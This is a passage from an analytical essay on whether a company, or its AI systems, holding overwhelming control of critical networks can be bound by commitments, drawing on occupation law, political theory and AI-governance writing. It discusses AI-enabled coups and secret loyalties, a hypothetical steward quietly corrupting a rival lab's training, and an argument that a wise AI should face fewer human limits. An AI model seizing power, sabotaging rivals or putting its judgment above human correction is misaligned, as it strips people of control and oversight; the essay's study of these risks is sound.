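In 2026 AI companies also made promises outside any trust. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company and check its systems. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House, agreeing to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court.

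Embedded evaluators resemble protecting powers and share their main weakness, which is needing the consent of whoever they inspect. A contract could give them a right to see particular systems and publish what they find, and they could then sue for access. But the company drafts the contract and can decline to renew it. Evaluators would still be valuable, as the League's mandates commission was, because they could find out what a company was doing and object.

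California has turned one kind of voluntary promise into a legal duty. Under a law that took effect in January 2026, developers of the most powerful models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company may still change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the law holds it only to its latest promise.

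| Promise | Who could compel performance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's commitments to California (2025) | The attorney general, in a San Francisco court | Depends on one office's willingness to sue |
| Following a published safety framework | California's attorney general, through fines | The company can revise the framework |
| Control of Anthropic's board by its trust | The trustees, by electing directors; the company and large stockholders, in court | Stockholders can change the trust |
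| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, if their contract gives them rights | The company can let the contract lapse |
| The White House accord | No one in court; the government through contracts and pressure | Depends on what the president wants |

The promises near the bottom of the table may still matter. The federal government buys AI services and can cause trouble for a company that embarrasses the president. Investors can also sue over false statements, so a company that falsely claimed to have an external auditor would be taking a real risk. But investors would be suing over their financial losses, and a company that openly announced it was dropping the auditor would not have deceived them.

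Anthropic has already shown how easily a company can withdraw a promise of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge, so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Its reasoning had some merit, since a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But the company was judging its own promise. Under earlier versions of the policy, its board had to consult the trustees about changes but didn't need their agreement, and nobody outside the company had any right to object.

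All of these arrangements require a court or a state that is stronger than the steward. The San Francisco court can enforce OpenAI's agreement because officials who will carry out the court's orders can reach the company's offices, staff and bank accounts. The 21 days' notice is useful only if the attorney general can still stop the change on the last day. But the company in the opening scene runs the networks that the banks and courts depend on. A judge could rule against it, but the ruling would take effect only if the company allowed it to, and any later promise would depend on the company's ability to bind itself.

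Ordinary litigation may also be too slow to help before that point. Musk's lawsuit took 21 months to reach a verdict that did not address his main complaint, while the attack in the scene ended within months. Someone who sued the company on the day the first ministry gave it access would probably still have been waiting for a trial when the company became powerful enough to ignore a judgment.

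## Whether a steward stronger than everyone else can bind itself

A steward that no court can overrule comes close to being a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a decision-maker that can defeat any internal or external threat to its existence or supremacy and can control the major features of its territory, such as taxes and the allocation of land. No country could expel the company in the opening scene without losing its own power grid, but the company is not yet a singleton because it does not collect taxes or draw borders.

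Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and a moral code that all its followers enforce on one another. He thought a singleton could prevent arms races and a scramble for resources in space. But a bad singleton, unlike an ordinary state that ruins itself, has no neighbours to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example. Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technologies might keep it in power forever.

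Nick Bostrom considered it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He reasoned that people had moved from hunter-gatherer bands to states and then to international bodies, and that a lead in AI might let one agency stop the others from catching up. He also thought that widespread encryption could work against a singleton. He made this estimate two decades ago and did not say when a singleton would form. Recent writers more often describe the conditions for such an outcome than estimate its probability. Forethought's forecast of something like a world government depends on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, thinks that tyranny may be the default result of automating governments and companies, though a tyrant in one country could still have rivals abroad.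 The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that one AI project would pull far ahead, because he expects progress to come from many small improvements that spread between firms.

Nobody has good evidence for a precise probability that a steward will control the whole world. But a steward could be stronger than every available enforcer without controlling the world, and it would be almost as hard to bind as one that did.

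### Hobbes's objection

In the chapter *Of Civil Laws* of *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) denied that a supreme ruler could bind itself. The sovereign makes the laws and can repeal them, so it can free itself from any law that troubles it, and someone who can be free whenever he likes is free already. Hobbes concluded that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", whether the sovereign is a king or an assembly.

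This is hard to fault as an account of legal duty. If a chief executive writes a rule for his own company and nobody else has a say in it, he can rewrite it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. But the word "only" leaves room for other kinds of constraint. A ruler may depend on people who would desert him if he released himself, though he remains free to do so. He may also be able to put something out of his own reach, for instance by destroying it.

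### Why English kings began to repay their loans

In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. At the end of the year he paid the interest, kept the principal and made his lenders renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628. The early Stuart kings got most of their loans under threat and repaid them late if at all, which is roughly how Hobbes's sovereign would treat a creditor.

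Lenders lent the English government far more after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gave James II's throne to William and Mary. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) attributes the change to new institutions that stopped the Crown from altering its bargains alone. The king now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented the sort of people who lent him money. Parliament also earmarked taxes to pay the interest on long-term loans, and judges could keep their posts even if they displeased the king.

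The king could still have tried to ignore all this. North and Weingast give two reasons why he did not. Parliament's supporters had removed two kings in forty years, so he had to take the threat of removal seriously, and Parliament gave him enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France. They add that the earlier opposition to the Crown would probably have failed if the English king, like those of France and Spain, had commanded a standing army that could put down the first uprising.

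The same war also gave the government a reason to borrow more, so the growth in debt does not measure trust alone. In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) asks whether the settlement changed English politics or merely wrote down changes that had already happened. The second answer would be more worrying for AI stewardship, since it would mean that the written limits held because the king already depended on Parliament, and that the same words would have done little to restrain a king who did not.

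North and Weingast argue that a ruler's concern for reputation is not enough to make him keep his promises. Medieval kings mostly repaid their lenders because they expected to borrow again. But Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants could lend on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France confiscated the Templars' wealth in similar circumstances. War also weakened this incentive, because a king who might lose his throne this year cared little about his credit in ten years' time. An AI steward is likely to take power during an emergency, when it too would discount the future heavily.

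### People who have to act together

Parliament could remove James II only because people who disliked each other cooperated. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can get away with wronging one group if the others stand aside, and no group wants to resist alone.

The English Crown gave many towns new charters that shut its Whig opponents out of local politics. Those towns returned 104 members of Parliament in the mid-1680s, and only one was a Whig. The Tories, who supported the king, had little reason to object. Between 1686 and 1688 James II turned on them as well, and they joined the Whigs in removing him.

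A company that holds the hospital records of thirty countries could exploit one small country's records and leave the rest alone, and each of the other twenty-nine governments would be safer keeping quiet. A written limit is useful even if no court can enforce it, because it establishes in advance which act should bring the governments together. If the company has promised that misuse of any country's records will count as a breach against all of them, each government at least knows what the others are supposed to do.

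Officials have the same problem. A ruler needs administrators to carry out his orders, and they can stall, but one who stalls alone will probably lose her job. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that well-known human rights laws let each official expect colleagues to resist an illegitimate order too. This is a reason to publicise a steward's limits among its own engineers as well as the public.

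Limits that depend on this kind of cooperation often fail. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years. If constitutions kept failing at that rate, about one in nine would last fifty years.

### A ruler who wants to be removable

Rulers sometimes have a reason to let others punish them. The economist Roger Myerson (2008) explains why in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, using a model in which an island's ruler has to fight off challengers who appear at random. In the model, the ruler needs captains to fight for him, and they fight only if they expect him to pay them afterwards. Once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money.

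Suppose the ruler's captains meet at a court, where all of them learn if he cheats any of them, and that they would then refuse to fight for him again. Myerson calls this a weak court, because the ruler stays in power until the next challenger arrives. A strong court can remove him from power at once.

In his numerical example, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each side has 30 captains who need 2.5 a year each, or 75 in total. A ruler who keeps paying can expect income with a present value of 100. A ruler with a weak court who cheats can expect 360, because he keeps all the revenue until somebody attacks. The captains can work this out too, so nobody fights for him. With a strong court, cheating is worth nothing, so they can believe his promise.

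Myerson's formula also implies that a ruler with a weak court can credibly promise less as rivals become rarer. If the two sides are evenly matched, he can credibly promise his captains at most 40% of his revenue when a challenger comes every five years, and about 8% when one comes every century. If no challenger will ever come, he can credibly promise nothing. A singleton has no challengers, so its promises would be believable only if people could remove it from within, without waiting for a rival.

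Myerson's ruler accepts such people because he cannot recruit an army without them. The company in the scene depends on the ministries in a similar way, but only until it has all their passwords. If the ministries want the power to shut down the company's system, they need to demand it before handing over the last passwords. Even then, the bargain may protect only some people. Myerson's court protects the ruler's captains, not the islanders who pay the taxes. A steward's engineers and allied governments could likewise hold it to its promises to them while it broke its promises to everyone else.

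### When a steward would keep its promise

These accounts suggest a simple test, although none of these scholars puts it in quite this form. Let G be what a steward gains by breaking a promise, and L what it loses if the people it depends on withdraw their cooperation. Let p be the chance that enough of them do withdraw. A steward that cares only about gains and losses keeps the promise when

p × L ≥ G

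Suppose the company has promised to leave a country's hospital networks after two years, and staying would be worth 30 to it. The numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | p | L | p × L | Does the company leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, suppliers and governments seldom act together | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | No |
| They probably would act together | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| As above, but an emergency makes the company count later losses at half their value | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | No |
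| Automation has replaced most of the people it needed | 1 | 20 | 20 | No |

When L is 100, the company leaves if p is at least 0.3, and better organisation, clearer rules and a free press could all help p reach that level. Once automation has cut L to 20, these measures are not enough, because the company would do better by staying even if every engineer resigned and every government cancelled its contract at once.

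Military occupants usually need some cooperation. *The Problem of Credible Commitment in Reconstruction* argues that people under occupation will not trust reforms unless something makes the commitment to those reforms last, and that reconstruction fails without this trust. An occupant that wants its reforms to work therefore has something to lose if people distrust it. A steward whose systems can run the hospitals without local staff loses much less if the staff distrust it.

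Automation could do the same inside a single state. Fisher points out that an institution fails today if enough of its people leave, and that most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians. He expects both checks to disappear once machines do the work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made related arguments in their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Forethought takes three dangers from the report, and each changes a term in the test. If AI systems are loyal to one leader, he loses less when people desert him, so L falls. Secret loyalties lower p, because people cannot unite against something they have not noticed. If only a small group has the best tools for strategy and cyberwarfare, it has more to gain from a breach and less to fear from resistance.

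A steward might also keep its word because it wants to, which amounts to a low G. Nate Soares relies on this when he expects a competent group to hand the future back. He may be right about some groups, but outsiders cannot observe G, and the next chief executive may have a different one.

### Several holders instead of one

A steward could replace the missing outside enforcer by sharing its power, so that several governments or companies each hold part of the system and all must agree before it acts. This works only if the other holders have real power of their own. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions restrain dictators only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens people who might challenge the leader. By that argument, a committee that approves the steward's plans but could not run or stop the system would not restrain the steward.

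Some of this division already exists. Forethought notes that essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and that the factories and machines take a long time to replace. During the early stages of rapid AI progress, those countries could therefore bargain with whoever was ahead, which would keep L high in the test until the leader could make its own chips.

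The holders could remove this limit by agreeing to merge their shares. One could also pull ahead of the rest, or each could do as it pleased in its own part, as the four powers did in Germany. They may not want to share widely either. In Myerson's example, a group of equals facing a rival force of 30 prefers to stay at 22 members, because each new member takes an equal share of the rewards. A coalition of AI powers would have the same reason to close its membership early.

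Using several AI providers is less of a safeguard if the same people check all of them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that checks which work separately on a central bank or a court begin to fail together when the body they restrain is vastly more capable than its overseers, because every check requires the overseers to understand what that body is doing. Three independent safeguards that each have a 20% chance of failing will all fail together less than 1% of the time. If all three depend on the same committee's poor understanding, the figure could be close to 20%.

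### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If automation removes the soldier who might refuse an order to shoot, designers could build AI systems that refuse such orders. Forethought suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, backed by testing and by security that limits even senior executives' access to the systems. In 2025, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues made a fuller case for AI agents that serve their users loyally but will not break the law for them.

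Such systems would restore part of p, since a leader who wanted to break the law would again need the cooperation of something that might refuse. Machines could even refuse more reliably than people, who get frightened. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, so a mistake in training could make every copy obey, whereas an army of human soldiers contains some who will refuse.

An AI that obeys the law can bind its master only if someone else makes the law. A system that obeyed every rule in force in Amsterdam in August 1941, including the Reichskommissar's ordinance, would have helped to collect the bonds. To refuse, it would have needed a rule about which laws counted, something like the Hague limits on an occupant's legislation. A steward that controls the legislature, like Hobbes's sovereign, can repeal any law its AI refuses to break.

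Whoever can retrain or replace the system can remove the refusal without changing any law. Rost thinks identifiable human institutions must hold the power to override such a system and be capable of using that power. By that standard, someone outside the company must be able to tell whether a new version will still refuse, so a legal right for the public to inspect the training isn't enough.

### What developers publish about their models

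Some developers already write down how their models should behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for its Claude models. It tells them never to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic asks. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by authority. OpenAI's own basic rules come first, and neither the businesses that build on its models nor their users can override them.

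Anthropic's rule is the more relevant here because it applies to the company as well as its customers. Yet the constitution also asks Claude not to resist when Anthropic corrects or retrains it. Claude may decline to help with a power grab, but it may not sabotage the training of a version that would help. There is a good reason for this restriction, since nobody could correct the mistakes of a model that fought off retraining, and that model would itself need binding. But it also means the company can remove the limit by retraining Claude. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has said that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

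OpenAI can rewrite its own top-level rules in the same way. Both companies revise these documents and expect to keep doing so, which is sensible while they are still learning how models behave. No regulator or court has to approve a new version.

Publication still helps, because researchers can compare a model's behaviour with the text, and employees can point to a sentence when a manager asks them to train the refusal away. In Weingast's terms, the text gives people something to coordinate on. Publication would do more if the company needed an outsider's consent to change its rules on seizing power, much as the king needed Parliament's consent to change a loan. The outsider would also have to control something the company needed to train a model, such as one of two keys required to use the computers, or the company could go ahead without asking.

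### A binding that nobody can undo

A steward might try to answer Hobbes by building an enforcer it could not switch off, such as a separate AI that would stop the steward from breaking its promises. Forethought thinks that advanced AI could make commitments binding indefinitely. But an enforcer able to overpower the steward would be the strongest agent in the world, and nobody could bind it. If its instructions were wrong, people would never be able to change them.

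A binding commitment can protect a wrong, as one did in the United States before the Civil War. Congress tried to keep the numbers of slave and free states equal, which gave the South a veto in the Senate. Weingast describes this arrangement in *American Civil War Project* as a credible commitment that the national government would not harm slavery. Northern attacks on slavery could not succeed while the veto lasted, so most Northerners did not attempt them. Enslaved people, whom the arrangement harmed most, had no say in it. It broke down when the government failed to extend it to new territories, and the country went to war in 1861. If a machine had enforced the arrangement, it might not have broken down.

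One reply is that a steward can limit its own powers without limiting anyone else's choices. Barring the company from ever cutting off a country's electricity leaves later generations free to run their grids as they like, while requiring it to run the grids forever under the rules of 2026 does not. The distinction is useful but imperfect, since a permanent ban on some capability could leave people without it when they need it to stop a pandemic.

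Forethought's proposal that major commitments should expire needs care when applied to limits on a steward. If a limit lapses after twenty years while the steward's power continues, the steward can escape it by waiting. It would be safer for the power to lapse and the limit to stay until others agreed to lift it.

The English settlement suggests another answer. The Crown could still change the terms of its loans in a crisis, as long as Parliament agreed. Hobbes was right that whoever can bind can release, but the power to release can belong to someone other than the party that is bound. This answer requires someone independent of the steward to give consent, and a true singleton would have nobody like that unless it kept some people in a position to refuse.

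Permanent commitments could trap later generations, but a steward that refused all binding commitments could also trap them whenever it chose. This is a reason to prefer commitments that are slow, rather than impossible, to undo. In 1641 the English opposition destroyed the central machinery the Crown had used to enforce its attacks on property. When Parliament later became supreme, it lacked that machinery too, and many interests would have opposed even a small new version because it might grow. A steward could similarly dismantle the means of controlling other countries' networks, so that rebuilding them would take many people years. Later generations could still rebuild them, but the steward could not do so quickly or in secret.

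## Which limits on an occupant still apply to an AI steward

Occupation law and the practice around it suggest seven limits for anyone who wants to bind an AI steward, including the steward itself. An occupant gains no title by controlling territory. It has to respect the existing law, eventually leave, preserve the public property it manages and protect the inhabitants. It owes outsiders some account of what it does, and it should not be the final judge of its own conduct.

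A limit on occupying armies can carry over to an AI steward in three separate ways. The reason for it may still hold, its content may still be clear enough for two honest observers to agree on whether the steward has broken it, and someone may still be able to enforce it. The ban on torture, for example, has a good reason and fairly clear content everywhere, but in many prisons nobody can enforce it.

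Where no court can overrule the steward, its main restraint is the fear of losing other people's cooperation. People withdraw their cooperation only over breaches they notice, so a limit works better if everyone can see when the steward has broken it.

### The seven limits

Heffter, the German jurist who separated occupation from conquest in 1844, also considered which limits remained once a conqueror had fully taken over a state. The notes to *The Origins of the Concept of Belligerent Occupation* (2008) quote his view that the conqueror could choose the form of government and dispose of state property without following the old state's rules, but had to respect general human rights and the inhabitants' private rights. Heffter kept only the limits that protected people, not those that protected the state. This is a sensible first guess for an AI steward, but some of the limits he dropped should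 also apply, because people depend on institutions and public property.

Under occupation law, controlling a territory does not give the occupier title to it. This rule protected the displaced government, but the inhabitants' right to choose their own future supports it equally well. A company that runs a grid does not gain the right to decide who gets electricity. The rule does not apply to the company's own system, just as it does not require a departing army to leave its tanks behind. Outsiders can refuse to recognise a steward's title, but that would matter only to a steward that wanted to sell concessions or borrow against future revenue.

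The duty to respect existing law depended more on the displaced government, which had made the laws. Part of the reason for it remains without that government, as it did in Hebron, because people rely on the law as it stands. What the duty requires depends on which baseline people agree on. Breaches would also be hard to see, because a company that runs the software seldom needs to repeal anything. It can change which patients an appointment system calls first without changing the health law.

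The rule that an occupant's tenure is temporary depended on there being someone to take power back. The drafters of the Hague rules expected a peace treaty between the two enemies to end an occupation, but an AI steward may have nobody to sign one with. It still has a reason to leave, because it claimed power on the basis of an emergency, and that claim should expire when the emergency ends. Someone has to set the end date or trigger in advance. Rost takes the Roman dictator as the nearest historical model. A dictator served for at most six months and could preserve the constitutional order but not alter it. Cincinnatus, the standard example, dealt with a military crisis in 458 BC within sixteen days and resigned. Four centuries later, Sulla held the office without a time limit and Caesar became dictator for life, and each commanded an army that nobody in Rome could resist. A fixed end date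 would not stop a ruler with that much power, but it would let everyone see when he had overstayed.

Under Article 55 of the Hague Regulations, an occupant must manage public land and buildings by the rules of usufruct, the right to use property and take its produce while preserving its capital. An occupant may sell the olives from a public grove but not cut down the trees. The rule protected the state that owned the grove, and the same reason applies to an AI steward, whose successor will need working power stations and hospitals. The rule is harder to apply to data, because copying hospital records leaves the originals intact but patients cannot recover the privacy they lose. The most important capital may be the staff's ability to manage without the company's system, because people lose skills they no longer use. Each ministry could test this by running its own network for a week every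 year with the company disconnected. If a ministry failed, everyone would know that the company had used up capital it should have preserved, although by then the ministry might have little power to object.

The rules that protect persons have always been owed to the people governed, so they do not depend on a previous sovereign. Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention keeps them in force even after annexation, and according to *Occupied Territory*, a reference entry on humanitarian law, international courts have confirmed that an occupant must also meet its human rights obligations. The rules are unusually detailed and ban hostage-taking, deportation, collective punishment and the use of coercion to obtain information. But the drafters had soldiers in mind and did not address systems that predict who will join a protest or steer what people read. The company could probably read a journalist's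 medical file without anyone noticing, whereas everyone would notice if it blacked out a city as a punishment.

Occupation law requires fairly little reporting. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupant must publish new criminal rules in the inhabitants' own language before they take effect. It must also tell the protecting power about any prosecution that could lead to death or at least two years in prison. The League's mandates also required annual reports. These duties depended mainly on an outside enforcer to read the reports and object. The reason for them is stronger with AI, because outsiders can't watch a model the way they can watch an army. It is easy to list what a steward must report, such as every network it entered and every rule it changed. Outsiders would notice a missing report at once, but they might never detect a false one if the steward kept the only logs.

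The rule against judging one's own case is the weakest of the seven limits in occupation law itself. Chehtman explains that an occupant may remove judges, appoint its own officers to local courts and cut those courts off from appeal courts outside the territory. The rule is older in domestic law. In 1610 Sir Edward Coke, one of England's senior judges, held that London's College of Physicians could not be both judge and party when it fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising without its licence, because it was entitled to half of such fines. A steward without an outside enforcer would judge its own case on larger questions, including whether the emergency was over and whether anyone was fit to succeed it. The rule is easy to write as a list of questions that someone else will decide, but those decisions take effect only if an outsider controls something the steward needs.

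| Limit | What it mainly rested on | Does the reason hold? | Is the content clear? | Can anyone make it stick? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No title from control | Prior holder and people governed | Yes | Yes, for authority over people | Partly, by refusing recognition |
| Respect for existing law | Prior holder | In part | Only with an agreed baseline | Weakly, because small changes go unseen |
| Temporary tenure | Recipient of control | Yes | Yes, with a date or a measurable trigger | Better than most, because everyone sees a missed date |
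| Preservation of capital | Prior holder | Yes | For equipment and skills, but not for data | Only while staff can still manage alone |
| Protection of persons | People governed | Yes | Mostly | Against open abuse, but not secret abuse |
| Reporting to others | Outside enforcer | Yes, more strongly | Yes | Against missing reports, but not false ones |
| No judging one's own case | Outside enforcer | Yes, more strongly | Yes | Only if an outsider holds something the steward needs |

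Every limit in the table keeps some of its justification even when a steward has displaced nobody, so the steward cannot use that fact to dismiss them all. The duty to respect existing law keeps the least, which is awkward for the model because that duty, set out in Article 43, is central to occupation law.

### Three decisions for the company

Suppose that in the second month of the attack the company finds intruders inside a country's payment system. The law there requires banks to process payments every working day. The company shuts the system down for two days, immediately tells the central bank why, removes the intruders and restores payments. It may do this because the attack "absolutely prevented" compliance, in the words of Article 43, and the shutdown was short, public and easy to reverse. If the banks dispute that two days were necessary, someone other than the company should settle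 the dispute afterwards.

A year later another country's parliament votes to end the company's access to its grid. The company cuts the power to the capital for one night as a warning. It may not do this, whoever governed the grid before. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention bans collective penalties, and the residents who lost power had done nothing. The company also made itself the judge of a dispute about its own position. If it had left as the parliament asked, and attackers had then reached the hospitals, it would not have punished anybody, but it would have owed the country a warning and an orderly handover.

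Then a laboratory in a country that never gave the company access begins to train a system that might match the company's own. The company could quietly corrupt the training. If it does nothing, the new system might start another attack, or it might become a rival that forces the company to keep its promises. Occupation law doesn't cover this choice, because it governs how an army treats people under its authority, and the company has no authority over this laboratory. The law on the use of force between states would normally forbid such sabotage. But that law also lets states defend themselves and one another against attack, and nobody could defend this laboratory from the company. A steward would probably face this decision early, and it matters more than the other two.

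### A wise steward without limits

Limits on an AI steward do the most harm when the steward is good. Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that nearly all past societies made terrible moral mistakes and that it would be very suspicious if ours were an exception. A steward that respects existing law preserves the mistakes in it. He also thinks it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for the decisions it produces. We do not let children vote, and we do not poll people who know nothing about cancer before choosing which treatments to develop.

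Adelstein expects most future beings to be digital, so he adds that an AI more likely than people to count digital beings' interests might benefit billions of them for every person who lost a say. He also writes that if it is wrong for AI systems to rule people, systems that reason better than we do about morality would probably know it and act accordingly. He wants strong tests before any handover and would make an early one reversible, so he does not argue for an unlimited steward, but his reasons would make each limit look like an obstacle.

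The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the classic reply to an older version of this argument. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he examined "guardianship", the idea that a specially qualified few should govern. Guardians would need moral understanding, a lasting commitment to the public good and technical knowledge, and he thought it practically impossible to find people with all three. He also argued that technical knowledge does not settle questions of value. His 1985 book on nuclear weapons discussed decisions that citizens had in effect left to specialists. An expert can estimate how many people a nuclear strategy might kill, but cannot determine from physics how large a risk of war a country should accept to deter an enemy.

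AI weakens part of Dahl's case against guardianship. Rost points out that a superintelligent system might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human group could have, so the objection to guardianship would need other grounds. Dahl's argument about value still holds unless there are moral facts that the AI can find. Even then, people would need some way to tell a virtuous guardian from one that merely appeared virtuous. Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund's argument that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to be in charge.

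The Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit has an objection that would apply even to a steward with perfect judgment. He defines freedom as the absence of domination, and a person is dominated when someone else has the uncontrolled power to interfere in her life, whether or not they use it. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master allows it. Likewise, if the company treated everyone well for fifty years, people would still be living by its permission. A health minister whose hospitals ran on the company's system would also think twice before criticising it, even if the company never threatened her.

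C. S. Lewis thought that "a tyranny sincerely exercised for the good of its victims" might be the most oppressive kind, because it treats adults like infants. *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti 2015) quotes this complaint from his essay on punishment.

The defender of the wise steward can answer that delay kills people. Malaria causes about 600,000 deaths a year, most of them young children. If the steward designed a treatment that ended the disease and national assemblies took twelve months to approve it, several hundred thousand people would die in the meantime. They would have been free in Pettit's sense, but that would do little to console their parents. Some assemblies would also mistakenly reject a treatment that worked.

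Much of this harm is avoidable, because the limits restrict what a steward may impose, not what it may offer. It can publish the treatment the day it discovers it, and any country that wants it can start at once. The case is harder when a country refuses a vaccine and spreads the infection to neighbours that wanted the vaccine. People who had no say in the limits would then die because of them. At most, a defender of limits can offer the steward permission to act now and answer for it later, as occupation law does for an occupant facing real necessity. But the steward would also supply the estimate of lives at stake, and could always inflate it to escape a limit.

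### Rost's six conditions

In the most systematic treatment of these objections, Rost (2026) draws on political theory and AI safety research to derive six conditions that any arrangement putting an artificial system in a governing role would have to meet. He considers an arrangement inadequate if it fails any one of them. He first applies each condition to an existing institution, then applies all six to an imagined superintelligent authority.

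He makes the imagined authority as acceptable as he can. It far exceeds human abilities but has power only over a defined field, such as checking compliance with treaties. Lower levels of government keep power over everything else. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and it must be reauthorised at fixed intervals. He also assumes that it sincerely tries to carry out its mandate.

| Condition | What it requires | Existing institution | Verdict on the superintelligent authority |
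|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the justification for its power | Secret risk scores in criminal sentencing | Structural failure, needs new theory |
| Accountability | It is open, answers for its decisions and faces sanctions | Central banks | Failure that depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Failure that depends on technical progress, though this is debatable |
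| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | The European Commission | Structural failure, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels cannot | The EU's early warning system | Structural failure, better design might repair it |
| Institutional resilience | Government keeps working if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure, better design might repair it |

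Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability itself and persists however people build the arrangement. His argument about legitimacy depends on the difference between hidden reasoning and reasoning people could not follow even if they saw all of it. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consult a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided the judges were warned about its limits. The company that made the score kept the method secret, but a statistician could have understood it. Better research tools might likewise reveal a secretive AI's reasoning. Rost thinks a superintelligent AI would still use reasoning beyond human minds, because that is where its advantage comes from, so citizens could not judge whether its reasons were acceptable.

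Non-domination fails for the reason Pettit gives. When an ordinary institution has too much power, people can rewrite its mandate or replace its officials, but if an AI steward dominates people because it is so much more capable than they are, no reform of the institution will end that domination.

Rost describes three ways a superintelligent authority would outgrow its field. Legislatures might give it more work because it did the first job so well. It might exceed its mandate in a crisis and receive approval afterwards. And complicated problems rarely stay within one field, so there would always be a neighbouring one to include. His European example shows how little a warning system may achieve. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected that a draft EU law on the right to collective action breached subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest level of government able to do a job should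 do it. The European Commission withdrew the draft, but said the reason was a lack of support among the member governments. Rost thinks independent courts with the power to enforce the authority's boundaries might contain this growth.

He also fears that a single authority would be a single point of failure. Several AI systems that checked one another might reduce that risk, and he suggests they would also be needed to reduce domination.

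The six conditions are useful mainly because they separate problems for engineers or constitutional lawyers from problems that nobody yet knows how to think about. But Rost admits that real institutions do not satisfy all six perfectly, so failing one does not by itself distinguish a superintelligent authority from a central bank. He claims that in human institutions the conditions mostly succeed or fail independently, and that the gap in ability makes three of them (legitimacy, accountability and non-domination) fail together. However, he tests each condition on a different institution. To show independence, he would need to test a single institution, such as a central bank, against all six.

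Rost considers the objection that his argument is circular because he defines the system as one that people cannot keep up with, then finds that they cannot supervise it. He replies that every existing institution would also have failed under a rigged framework, whereas his gives mixed results. Those results show that his conditions are reasonable for human institutions, but not that any superintelligent system could have met them. For legitimacy and non-domination, the negative result does follow almost directly from the definition. His better reply is that the failures reveal that political theory has always assumed rulers and subjects have roughly similar minds.

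Rost may also exaggerate how much people would be unable to follow. Solutions are often much easier to check than to find. Most chess players could not solve a hard problem in an hour but can see in a minute why the published answer works. A steward could agree to act only on plans it can justify in that way, and lose some but not all of its advantage. In the other direction, he classes accountability as a technical problem although he argues that its parts fail together when the gap is large enough, and he concedes that the label may understate the trouble. He runs an organisation that studies how to govern AI systems more capable than their overseers, so he has an interest in the problem being seen as important, though his conclusion does not encourage building such systems.

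The company in the opening scene would fail several of these conditions, since no constitution defines its field and nobody reauthorises it. A military occupant would also fall short, because the people it rules never accepted its authority and can seldom remove it. Occupation law still binds the occupant, because it was written for rulers without legitimacy and its limits don't depend on their gaining any. An AI steward that could never satisfy Rost's condition of legitimacy would therefore still have limits to obey.

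### Rulers as trustees of the people they rule

Rost considers fiduciary theory the framework that best accommodates AI in government. A fiduciary, such as a guardian, has power over another person's affairs and must use it in that person's interest. If rulers are fiduciaries, they owe their duties directly to the people they rule, whether or not they displaced a previous sovereign.

Criddle and Fox-Decent (2009), in *YJIL Symposium*, draw on Immanuel Kant's view that children have an innate right to their parents' care. Parents owe this care because they have put the child in their power, not because the child consented to be born. *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* (Fox-Decent and Criddle 2009) applies the same idea to states "or statelike actors", which must provide equal security under the rule of law to citizens and non-citizens because they have assumed irresistible powers.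 A company that nobody can expel from the world's networks fits this description fairly well.

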